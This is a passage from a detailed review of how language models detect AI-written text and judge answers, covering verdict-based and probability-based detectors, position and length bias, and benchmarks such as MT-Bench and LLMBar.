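The correlation is strong enough that general capability predicts accuracy well, but it doesn't show that capability is the cause. Newer models also have more recent training data, reason for longer and come from companies with more experience. Any two things that improved steadily between 2024 and 2026 would be correlated across these models.

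#### Release date

The models released between early September and mid-October 2026 ranged in accuracy from 35% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 to 86% for GPT-6 Astra, so release date alone can't explain the results. Anthropic released three models within about two weeks, and the stronger ones were more accurate: Opus 5.5 scored 81%, Sonnet 5.5 69% and Haiku 5.5 just over 53%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 54%, well above the newer Nemotron 3.5.

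Scores don't always improve from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 83%, three points below the September version. A difference of that size could easily come from the 50 retold stories.

#### Exposure to AI text

A model trained on recent web pages has been exposed to a great deal of AI writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text on quality-filtered web pages from August 2026, and think this exposure probably helps models detect it. They did not test this directly, because AI companies don't disclose their training data.

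The three Anthropic models were released within two weeks of each other and probably learned from broadly similar data, yet their accuracy differed by 28 points. This is some evidence that exposure is not the whole explanation. The near-chance scores of Yuan and colleagues' oldest judges on texts from their own generation are further evidence. However, a larger model may also memorize more of its training data, so exposure and capability could work together.

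Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Desai and colleagues tested four prompts with GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents. With a simple question, Sol correctly judged whether the ideas came from a human or an AI 85% of the time, and it attributed 23% of human ideas to AI. When the prompt added definitions, structured reasoning and a question about the prose, accuracy on ideas rose to 97% and the false-positive rate fell to 2%. Accuracy on prose rose only from 88% to 90%. Sol's training was the same in every run, so exposure during training can't by itself explain its accuracy on ideas.

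The long prompt may also have disadvantaged older models. In 2023, GPT-3.5 did worse when Bhattacharjee and Liu gave it a more structured prompt. Desai and colleagues counted uninterpretable replies as errors, so some of the early models' errors could be failures to follow the format. Most of the 2024 models ran without a reasoning stage, while nearly all the later ones had one. Some of the rise since GPT-4o therefore reflects added reasoning before the verdict, although ECI scores also include the benefits of reasoning.

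#### Open and closed models

Open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63% in October 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 had scored six months earlier.

Most of this gap comes from mixed documents. On prose, Kimi correctly classified 98.7% of fully human texts and 95.1% of fully AI texts, compared with 100% and 96.5% for Fable 5.2. But it identified AI prose built on human ideas only 62% of the time, compared with 81% for Fable 5.2, and AI ideas in human prose only 40% of the time, compared with 98%. General capability seems to matter most when ideas and wording come from different sources, since the best open model was nearly as good on fully human and fully AI texts.

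#### Have the models seen the answers?

Many of the 24 datasets were public before the newest models were trained, so those models could have learned the correct labels. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. A quarter were new human stories, a quarter were human retellings of AI stories, and Opus and Sol wrote the prose of the other half.

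Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly in 98.7% of these stories, compared with 99.2% of the fiction in the full collection. Sol's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.5% on prose and from 90.5% to 87.1% on ideas. Memorised labels therefore explain little of the two models' accuracy on fiction. But the judges themselves wrote the AI stories, so these results don't show how accurate they would be on new fiction by unfamiliar models.

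Another check used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Nobody knew for certain whether a human or an AI had written each one, so the researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of Pangram, which labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human. The kappa values here are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Pangram's "AI" articles called AI | Pangram's "human" articles called AI | Agreement | Kappa |
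|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% | 95.5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% | 92.9% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% | 78.6% | 0.44 |

A judge that called every article human would have agreed with Pangram 81.2% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did. Carbon and Opus 5.5 called over a fifth of Pangram's "AI" articles human, although they had missed only 1–3% of the fully AI texts in the datasets. They may do worse on current journalism, perhaps because newer models wrote some of it, as Desai and colleagues suggest, or Pangram may be wrong about some of the articles. The co-author from Pangram Labs matters here because the check assumes that the company's product gives the right answers.

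Together, the checks make it unlikely that release dates or memorised labels produced the correlation with ECI, but they do not separate the effect of capability from that of exposure to AI writing. That would require comparing models of equal ability trained on different amounts of AI text.

### What the strongest judges still get wrong

Documents with human ideas and AI prose remain the hardest type for the best judges. Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon recognised the prose as AI in only 81–83% of them in the full collection. The strict definition of AI prose accounts for some of the misses. When a model has changed 2% of the words in a person's essay, "human" is arguably the better label for the whole essay. A school that allows spelling corrections but not rewriting would need a judge that can tell how much a model contributed, which a single label for the prose does not show.

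Dates also seem to mislead judges, but the evidence is mixed. Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. When it used this argument on AI prose with human ideas, it judged the prose correctly 35% of the time, compared with its usual 80%. The argument is unsound for such texts because an old essay keeps its dates after a model polishes it.

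Desai and colleagues then took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas, about as many as they changed when they judged the original documents twice, so the years probably did not cause most of their verdicts. The models may have mentioned a date to support a conclusion they had reached in another way, or they may have relied on other signs of age that the edit left in place. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on the years. It changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from "human" to "AI", and its accuracy on ideas fell from 85% to 70%.

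The strongest judges also rarely identify the exact model that wrote a text. In a separate test with 2,542 texts by 34 models, Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for 35% of those from the other eight laboratories. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. This may be because Moonshot trained its model on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged.

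Naming the exact version was much harder. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. Familiarity clearly matters here, since a judge can hardly name a model that was absent from its training data. It can still recognise the text as AI-written because new models write in many of the same ways as older ones.

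## Detecting by probability: where small models did better

A language model can also be used to detect machine-generated text without being asked for a verdict. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how predictable a passage is to the model. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 models used this way. The best general detector among the fully trained models had only 125 million parameters. A model from the same family, more than fifty times as large, was often no better than guessing.

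### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes by choosing mostly tokens that it considers probable. People choose words for other reasons, so their writing usually contains more surprises. The simplest measure of this is the mean log-likelihood of a text with n tokens:

(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 to the four tokens of an invented sentence. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −0.83. If a person had used two less expected words, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02 in place of 0.4 and 0.3, the average would be −2.03. A detector labels a text as AI-written when its average is above a threshold.

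The weakness of this measure is that predictability also depends on the subject and the genre. A routine weather report is predictable whoever writes it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each passage with slightly reworded copies of itself:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

Here x is the passage, x̃ is a reworded copy and E is the average over many copies. Mitchell and colleagues made the copies by using T5, a model that fills gaps in text, to replace two-word spans covering about 15% of the passage. If a model wrote the passage, the text is already close to the most probable wording under that model, so most changes lower its probability. Changes to a person's wording can raise the probability as easily as lower it.

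The next example is also invented. Both passages have 20 tokens.

| | Weather report by a person | AI text on an obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | −40 | −60 |
| Mean log-likelihood per token | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| log p(x̃) for three reworded copies | −41, −38, −41 | −66, −63, −69 |
| Average of the copies | −40 | −66 |
| d(x) | 0 | 6 |

The weather report looks more like machine writing when judged by likelihood alone. Comparing each passage with reworded copies ranks the two correctly, because the subject affects the likelihood of a passage and its copies about equally.

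Researchers call d(x) "curvature" because it estimates how sharply the log-probability bends around the passage. Small changes in opposite directions cancel the slope, leaving the second derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues show that d(x) is approximately −½ tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal. A large positive d(x) means the passage is near a peak in log-probability.

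When five models each scored their own output, curvature raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.97 on news articles and from 0.82 to 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs. But a teacher or editor rarely knows which model may have written a text, so another model has to score it. Accuracy fell when Mitchell and colleagues tried this with three models, and the largest, GPT-J, was the worst at scoring text from the other two.

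### Twenty-three detectors and fifteen writers

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. Their detectors ranged from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and the 15 models that generated the text included GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each of these 15 models continued the first 20 tokens of human passages from Wikipedia and a collection of stories. The detectors scored 300 human and 300 AI texts by curvature, and T5 again produced the reworded copies.

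The table compares the smallest and largest detectors from OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

| Who wrote the AI text | AUC with OPT-125M | AUC with OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.87–0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Published average | 0.92 | 0.46 |

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.45 on ChatGPT's text. Mireshghallah and colleagues also report that OPT-125M came within 0.07, on average, of models scoring their own text. An average of 0.92 across all 15 writers would then require some of those models to score above 1, so the published averages may cover only some of the writers. The small model's advantage doesn't depend on these averages, because it is also clear on GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

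Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. For each model size they plotted, the fully trained copy was the worst detector and one from the middle of training was the best. The decline from the best copy to the fully trained one was greater for larger models.

### Why would a worse predictor detect better?

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the result mainly by model size. They found that a detector generally gives high likelihood and curvature to text from models at least as large as itself, and lower values to text from smaller models. A small detector therefore recognises text from a wider range of models. They also found that larger detectors predict human text better, which narrows the gap between human and AI text.

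The size rule doesn't fit all of Mireshghallah and colleagues' evidence. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so OPT-6.7B should have detected its text about as well as OPT-125M did, but it scored 0.67 to the smaller model's 0.81. The better fit to human text can account for this, because it reduces the gap whatever the size of the model that wrote the text. It can also account for the Pythia result, where a model became a worse detector without changing size. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that a partly trained model has not yet fitted its training data closely, so it is more likely to assign high probability to other models' writing.

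The rewording step may have put large detectors at a further disadvantage. T5 had 3 billion parameters in these experiments, and a 6.7-billion-parameter detector may assign low likelihood to T5's replacements in any text, human or AI. When Mireshghallah and colleagues used smaller versions of T5, the reworded copies became less fluent, curvature rose for both human and AI texts, and the two became harder to separate. But rewording can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-6.7B also gave most AI text no higher likelihood than human text, and measuring likelihood involves no rewording.

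Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a similar asymmetry in trained detectors. On news text, a detector trained on GPT-3's writing was 3.6 points less accurate on GPT-4's writing than a detector trained on GPT-4's. A detector trained on GPT-4's writing was 5.5 points less accurate on GPT-3's than one trained on GPT-3's. Pu and colleagues conjecture that medium-sized models leave a similar but wider range of traces in their writing. The finding concerns the texts used to train a detector, not the model that does the scoring, so it supports the size explanation only by analogy.

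### The 500 Turing test transcripts

Rathi and colleagues ran OPT-125M on the same 500 transcripts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 misjudged in 2024. They calculated the likelihood of the witness's words given everything earlier in the conversation. To measure curvature, they made five copies of each message and changed about 2% of each copy, making at least one change every time.

| Method | Accuracy on the 500 transcripts |
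|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 36.4% |
| OPT-125M, likelihood | 62% |
| Live interrogators | 64.8% |
| OPT-125M, curvature | 69% |

Likelihood correctly identified only 47.2% of the transcripts with the best GPT-4 witness. That witness's words were about as predictable as real people's, probably because its persona prompt led it to use misspellings and slang, which make text less predictable. Curvature worked better, and its average was higher for every kind of AI witness than for humans, but individual transcripts varied so much that many still fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

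The figures of 62% and 69% are optimistic because Rathi and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same transcripts. Choosing a single threshold this way can't explain the whole result, because an uninformative measure would reach only about 53% at its best threshold with 250 human and 250 AI transcripts, if the transcripts are independent. The more serious problem is that a threshold may not suit other material. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Fast-DetectGPT, a later version of DetectGPT, that flagged at most 5% of human texts in one collection. The same threshold flagged 25% in another collection.

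Even at 69%, Rathi and colleagues consider the method impractical where a false positive could harm someone. They had expected higher accuracy, citing 90% for OPT-125M on GPT-4's text in a later version of the Mireshghallah study. But Mireshghallah and colleagues found that detection improved with length up to about 75 to 100 tokens, and many chat messages are far shorter.

OPT-125M did much better than GPT-4 on these transcripts, but the two models differed in more than size. Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4 a question, while they took only probabilities from OPT-125M. A fair test of the effect of size would need probabilities from both models.

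### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as scorers

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way on other texts. OpenAI's service gave them the probability of each token in the text and of a few top alternatives, but not the full list. They estimated the missing probabilities, then applied Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no reworded copies:

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the log-probability would have if each token were drawn from the scoring model's own predictions.

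With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the average AUC was about 0.95 on texts from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Bao and colleagues, this closed 51% of the gap between an open-source scorer and a perfect score, which puts the open-source scorer at about 0.90. They suspect that small scorers do worse because their predictions differ too much from those of the large models that wrote the text. Mireshghallah and colleagues found almost the opposite.

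The two results may differ because the methods do. Fast-DetectGPT compares each text's probability with the value expected under the scoring model, so it adjusts for a large model's greater confidence, and it doesn't rely on T5's rewording. GPT-3.5 may also have had an advantage as a scorer because the "ChatGPT" texts were its own output and the others came from assistants with broadly similar training. Bao and colleagues highlight the result with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, although they also tested the more capable GPT-4.

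When Bhattacharjee and Liu asked GPT-3.5 directly, it almost never labelled ChatGPT's articles as AI-written. Bao and colleagues used GPT-3.5's probabilities instead and report an AUC of 0.98 on ChatGPT's text. The two studies used different texts, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference. GPT-3.5's probabilities contained evidence about who wrote a text that its answers did not reflect.

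A related method uses the scoring model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. *RepreGuard* (2025) compared scoring models and found that those with at least 7 billion parameters did consistently well, while smaller ones did not necessarily do badly.

### Newer writers and the five-scorer comparison

By 2025, the older probability methods often failed on text from new models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT on news text by GPT-5-Chat. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 4% of the AI texts, slightly fewer than random flagging would. The paper's own method caught 37%. Short texts were also difficult. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, on social media posts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human posts,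 Binoculars caught about 1% to 6% of the AI posts.

OPT-125M no longer stood out either when Hager and colleagues used it to run DetectGPT on the paired dialogues of the Inverse Turing Bench. DetectGPT scored 46.3%, compared with 89.4% for GPTZero.

Tang and colleagues found that detection by likelihood can do worse than chance. They used Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to score texts by eight newer models. The AUC was 0.38 on texts by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.41 on texts by the 27-billion-parameter version. Both models are larger than Falcon-7B, so under the size rule their text should look more probable than human text, but it looked less probable. On GPT-OSS-20B the AUC was 0.03, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would fix that case but make detection worse than chance on GPT-OSS-120B, where the AUC was 0.78.

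Their own method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), changes the context instead of the wording. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token just before it:

gain = log p(token | all earlier tokens) − log p(token | previous token)

CPD then subtracts the average gain implied by the model's probabilities at that point, adds up the differences and scales the total. AI texts tend to get higher totals. Without the subtraction, the AUC on the same collection falls from 0.94 to 0.58. Across three collections, CPD detected an average of 80% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Pangram and the best general-purpose judges did much better in 2026, though on other texts.

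Tang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with five scoring models. NTS in this table is another recent probability method.

| Scoring model | AUC, likelihood | AUC, Fast-DetectGPT (one model) | AUC, NTS | AUC, CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
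| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The smallest scorer was the best with NTS, the second best with CPD and the worst with likelihood. So small models no longer have a general advantage, and the choice of method now matters more than the choice of scorer. But the table doesn't show that large models are better either, because it covers only a narrow range of sizes, and Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the five, was the best only with the two methods that barely worked.

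Falcon-7B and its instruction-following version give the closest comparison, because they have the same size and design. Training the model to follow instructions lowered CPD's AUC from 0.94 to 0.80. The average score of AI texts hardly changed, from 4.57 to 4.62, but the average for human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49. *RepreGuard* found that instruction-following models were generally better scorers for its method, so this training isn't always harmful.

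A detector of this kind depends on the difference between a model's scores for human and AI text. Making the model better at predicting text can narrow that difference, as further training did for Pythia. How well a model predicts text is therefore not a reliable guide to how useful it will be for detection.

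## Choosing the better answer: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later judges

Model judges most often compare two answers to the same question, for example from two versions of a chatbot, and pick one or declare a tie. In 2023, GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at this task, although its lead in judging Turing test transcripts had been small and inconclusive. Later models have continued to improve on test sets where one answer is objectively better, but have improved much more slowly on those that measure agreement with people's preferences.

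### Agreement with people, 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the reply they prefer.

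Zheng and colleagues showed each model judge every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. An answer won only if the judge chose it both times. If the two verdicts conflicted, the pair counted as a tie.

| Chatbot Arena votes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with visitors, ties included (guessing: 33%) | 54% | 64% |
| Agreement when neither side chose a tie (guessing: 50%) | 83% | 87% |
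| Number of votes when neither side chose a tie | 1,567 | 1,944 |

When GPT-3.5 gave a clear verdict, it was almost as likely as GPT-4 to agree with the visitor. But GPT-3.5 gave clear verdicts less often, partly because it contradicted itself more when the order of the answers changed. Leaving out ties therefore hides most of GPT-4's advantage.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 understood the answers better than the experts did. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

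GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models it was comparing were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better.

### Verdicts that change with the order

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, then asked the judges to compare the two answers in both orders. This is a hard test because the two answers were sometimes almost indistinguishable, and a good judge should then call a tie both times. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge was consistent under four versions of the prompt.

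| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Default, with the assistants renamed | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| Shortened | 38.8% | 62.5% |
| Asks for two scores instead of a winner | 55.0% | 51.2% |

With the default prompt, GPT-3.5 favoured whichever answer came first on 50% of the pairs and whichever came second on 1.2%. GPT-4 favoured the first on 30% and the second on 5%. GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5 under three of the prompts, but not when the judges had to give scores.

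In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on answers from different models. Their judges compared Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and with the weaker Alpaca-13B. GPT-3.5 was also one of the judges.

| Answers compared (80 questions) | Verdicts that changed, GPT-3.5 | Verdicts that changed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 82.5% | 46.3% |
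| Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 52.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-4 rarely changed its verdict when one chatbot was clearly better, so the order of the answers affected its verdict mainly in close cases. GPT-3.5 still changed its verdict on more than half of the easier comparisons. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment, but evidently it still did.

GPT-3.5 preferred the second answer in this experiment, although it had preferred the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. It named Vicuna the winner over ChatGPT on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. The prompts differed, since Wang and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to their own prompt moved GPT-3.5's preference from the first position to the second. A user therefore can't correct for position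 bias by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to run each comparison in both orders.

Wang and colleagues tried a better procedure, in which the judge wrote an explanation before scoring. They ran it three times with the answers in each order and averaged the scores. They then compared the results with the majority verdict of three human annotators, who could choose either answer or a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Kappa | Accuracy, averaged verdicts | Kappa |
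|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.4% | 0.06 | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 52.7% | 0.24 | 62.5% | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 with the better procedure did better than GPT-4 without it. GPT-4's lead also shrank from about eight points to four, or three questions out of 80. Much of GPT-3.5's disadvantage on this set therefore came from instability that repeated questioning could average out.

Individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time, well above either model's rate. This comparison favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote was one of the three that determined the majority.

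### Longer answers and wrong sums

Judges may also prefer an answer because it is longer, which researchers call verbosity bias. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so every item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%) and GPT-4 in 2 of 23 (8.7%). Both judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

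A gap this large can't be due to chance, but the test may overstate GPT-4's resistance to padding, because GPT-4 wrote the padding itself. In the published example, the repeated items also contain the word "rephrased", which makes the repetition obvious. GPT-3.5 still preferred that answer and praised it for being more detailed.

GPT-4 did badly at grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave it two weak models' answers to ten problems, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. They write that GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness but give no figures for it.

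GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it graded wrongly. One was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when it answered on its own. When it had to choose between answers of $115 and $295, it wrote out the three correct subtotals, incorrectly added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct.

Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6 of 20. In some of these cases, it still copied a mistake from one of the answers into its own solution. Having GPT-4 solve the problem separately, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3 of 20. The sample is small, but the model was the same throughout, so its mathematical ability can't explain the improvement. A model that is able to solve a problem can still judge answers to it badly when it sees a wrong one.

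### LLMBar: when the worse answer looks better

People's preferences are a weak standard when both answers are acceptable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer per pair follows the instruction. Two experts who judged a sample of 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them.

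Zeng and colleagues contrast this with the 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench, where they put the rate expected from guessing at 50%. But the 63% figure includes ties, so guessing would give 33%. Without ties, people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, so the contrast remains but is smaller than the 63% figure suggests.

One hundred of the pairs are "natural", adapted from existing collections of human preferences. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer tends to look better. Zeng and colleagues made them in four ways:

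- For 134 pairs, they found a second instruction similar to the first. A weak model answered the right instruction, and the competing answer was a more polished reply to the other one.
- For 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it.
- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 deliberately wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong.
- They wrote the other 46 pairs by hand.

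The researchers then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and edited some.

#### Did GPT-3.5 fall below chance?

Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, but in their results they write that judges based on it barely got above chance. Both could be true of different prompts, and either way GPT-3.5's accuracy was probably close to 50%.

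Even a score clearly below 50% would be hard to interpret because of the filter. It kept a pair only if at most four of the eight ChatGPT verdicts were correct, so those verdicts had to average 50% or less on the remaining pairs. If the same filter were applied to a judge that tossed a coin, about 39% of its original tosses on the remaining pairs would be correct, although new tosses on those pairs would average 50%. The filter also exaggerates GPT-4's lead, because it removed pairs based on ChatGPT's correct verdicts but not GPT-4's.

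Better evidence of reversed verdicts comes from two reward models (models trained on preference data to score answers) that took no part in the filtering. On the 134 pairs of the first type, the model trained on language models' preferences was right 17.9% of the time and the one trained on human preferences 38.1%. The second model also scored only 30.4% on the 92 pairs of the next type. These scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing. Both models had apparently learned to favor qualities that usually accompany a good answer but here belonged to the bad one.

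GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have misjudged Turing test witnesses for a similar reason, since the persona prompts gave the AI witnesses a casual style that judges tend to trust. Rathi and colleagues did not select transcripts for having fooled GPT-3.5, so the model's below-chance score on them is stronger evidence of a reversal than its score on LLMBar.

GPT-4's results differed more between the two tasks. It scored well below chance on the Turing test transcripts, but with a plain prompt it was right on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. One possible reason is that a judge on LLMBar sees the instruction and can check each answer against it, while a judge reading a Turing test transcript has no similar reference for how real people write.

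#### Better prompts and consistent mistakes

GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose to 80.8% when the prompt included general rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer carries out the instruction. It reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. But with the same general rules, asking it to reason before giving its verdict lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning was often even more biased towards the better-looking answer.

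Position bias caused only a minority of GPT-4's errors. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 11% of the adversarial pairs when the order of the answers changed. One of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must have been correct, so those pairs account for only about 5.5 of its 27 percentage points of error. On about 21% of the pairs, it must have preferred the worse answer in both orders, and swapping the order can't reveal those mistakes.

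### Position and length bias in newer judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested two families of newer models on LLMBar, Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of the pairs when the order of the answers changed, while the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. Adding meaningless text to an answer biased the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts 54.7% of the time and the MiniMax models' about 13% of the time.

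Across the eight models, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with the rate at which verdicts changed when the order of the answers changed, so more accurate judges also tended to be more consistent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four MiniMax models had very similar results and the study therefore has closer to five independent judges than eight. Part of the correlation is also automatic, since a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders.

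Newer models haven't steadily become more consistent either. Zeng and colleagues' 2023 results for GPT-4 with a plain prompt imply that it changed its verdict on about 9% of LLMBar's pairs, less often than any of the MiniMax models. The prompts differed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was less biased. But among the four MiniMax models, the newest release, M2.7, changed its verdict most often.

Position bias also varies between models from the same developer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The result for GPT-4.1-mini is consistent with no overall preference, but a difference of four questions is too small to show that it was less biased than GPT-4o-mini.

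GPT-4's published results imply an accuracy of about 76% on all 419 LLMBar pairs with a plain prompt and about 87% with the best prompt. GLM-5.1, the most accurate model that Yang and colleagues tested, reached 90.0% in 2026. Qwen3-32B reached 67.8%, below GPT-4's accuracy three years earlier.

### Older models that agree with people as well as newer ones

The order of the models changes when researchers rank them by agreement with people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score answers to 1,994 questions. Each model compared a single answer with a reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong, rather than choosing the better of two answers. Three trained annotators did the same for every question.

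| Judge | Average kappa with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.813 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.790 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-4 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.005 |

Llama-3-70B and GPT-4.5 scored about the same, even though Llama-3-70B was older and much less capable. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat also scored almost the same as each other, slightly below an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

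Size mattered among the smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B barely agreed with the annotators, while the 3-billion-parameter version reached an agreement of 0.626. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 reached 0.798, and the 405-billion-parameter version did no better. A judge seems to need a certain level of ability for this task, beyond which other factors matter more.

GPT-5-chat's scores had a correlation of 0.809 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.880 for Llama-3-70B. GPT-5-chat may have applied a different standard from the annotators, for example by being stricter about partly correct answers. Being harsher by the same amount on every answer can't explain its lower correlation, because that would leave the correlation unchanged.

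Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the test set. Their Judge's Verdict set has 200 technical questions from Han and colleagues' collection. PandaLM is another collection of paired answers with human preferences.

| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
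| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

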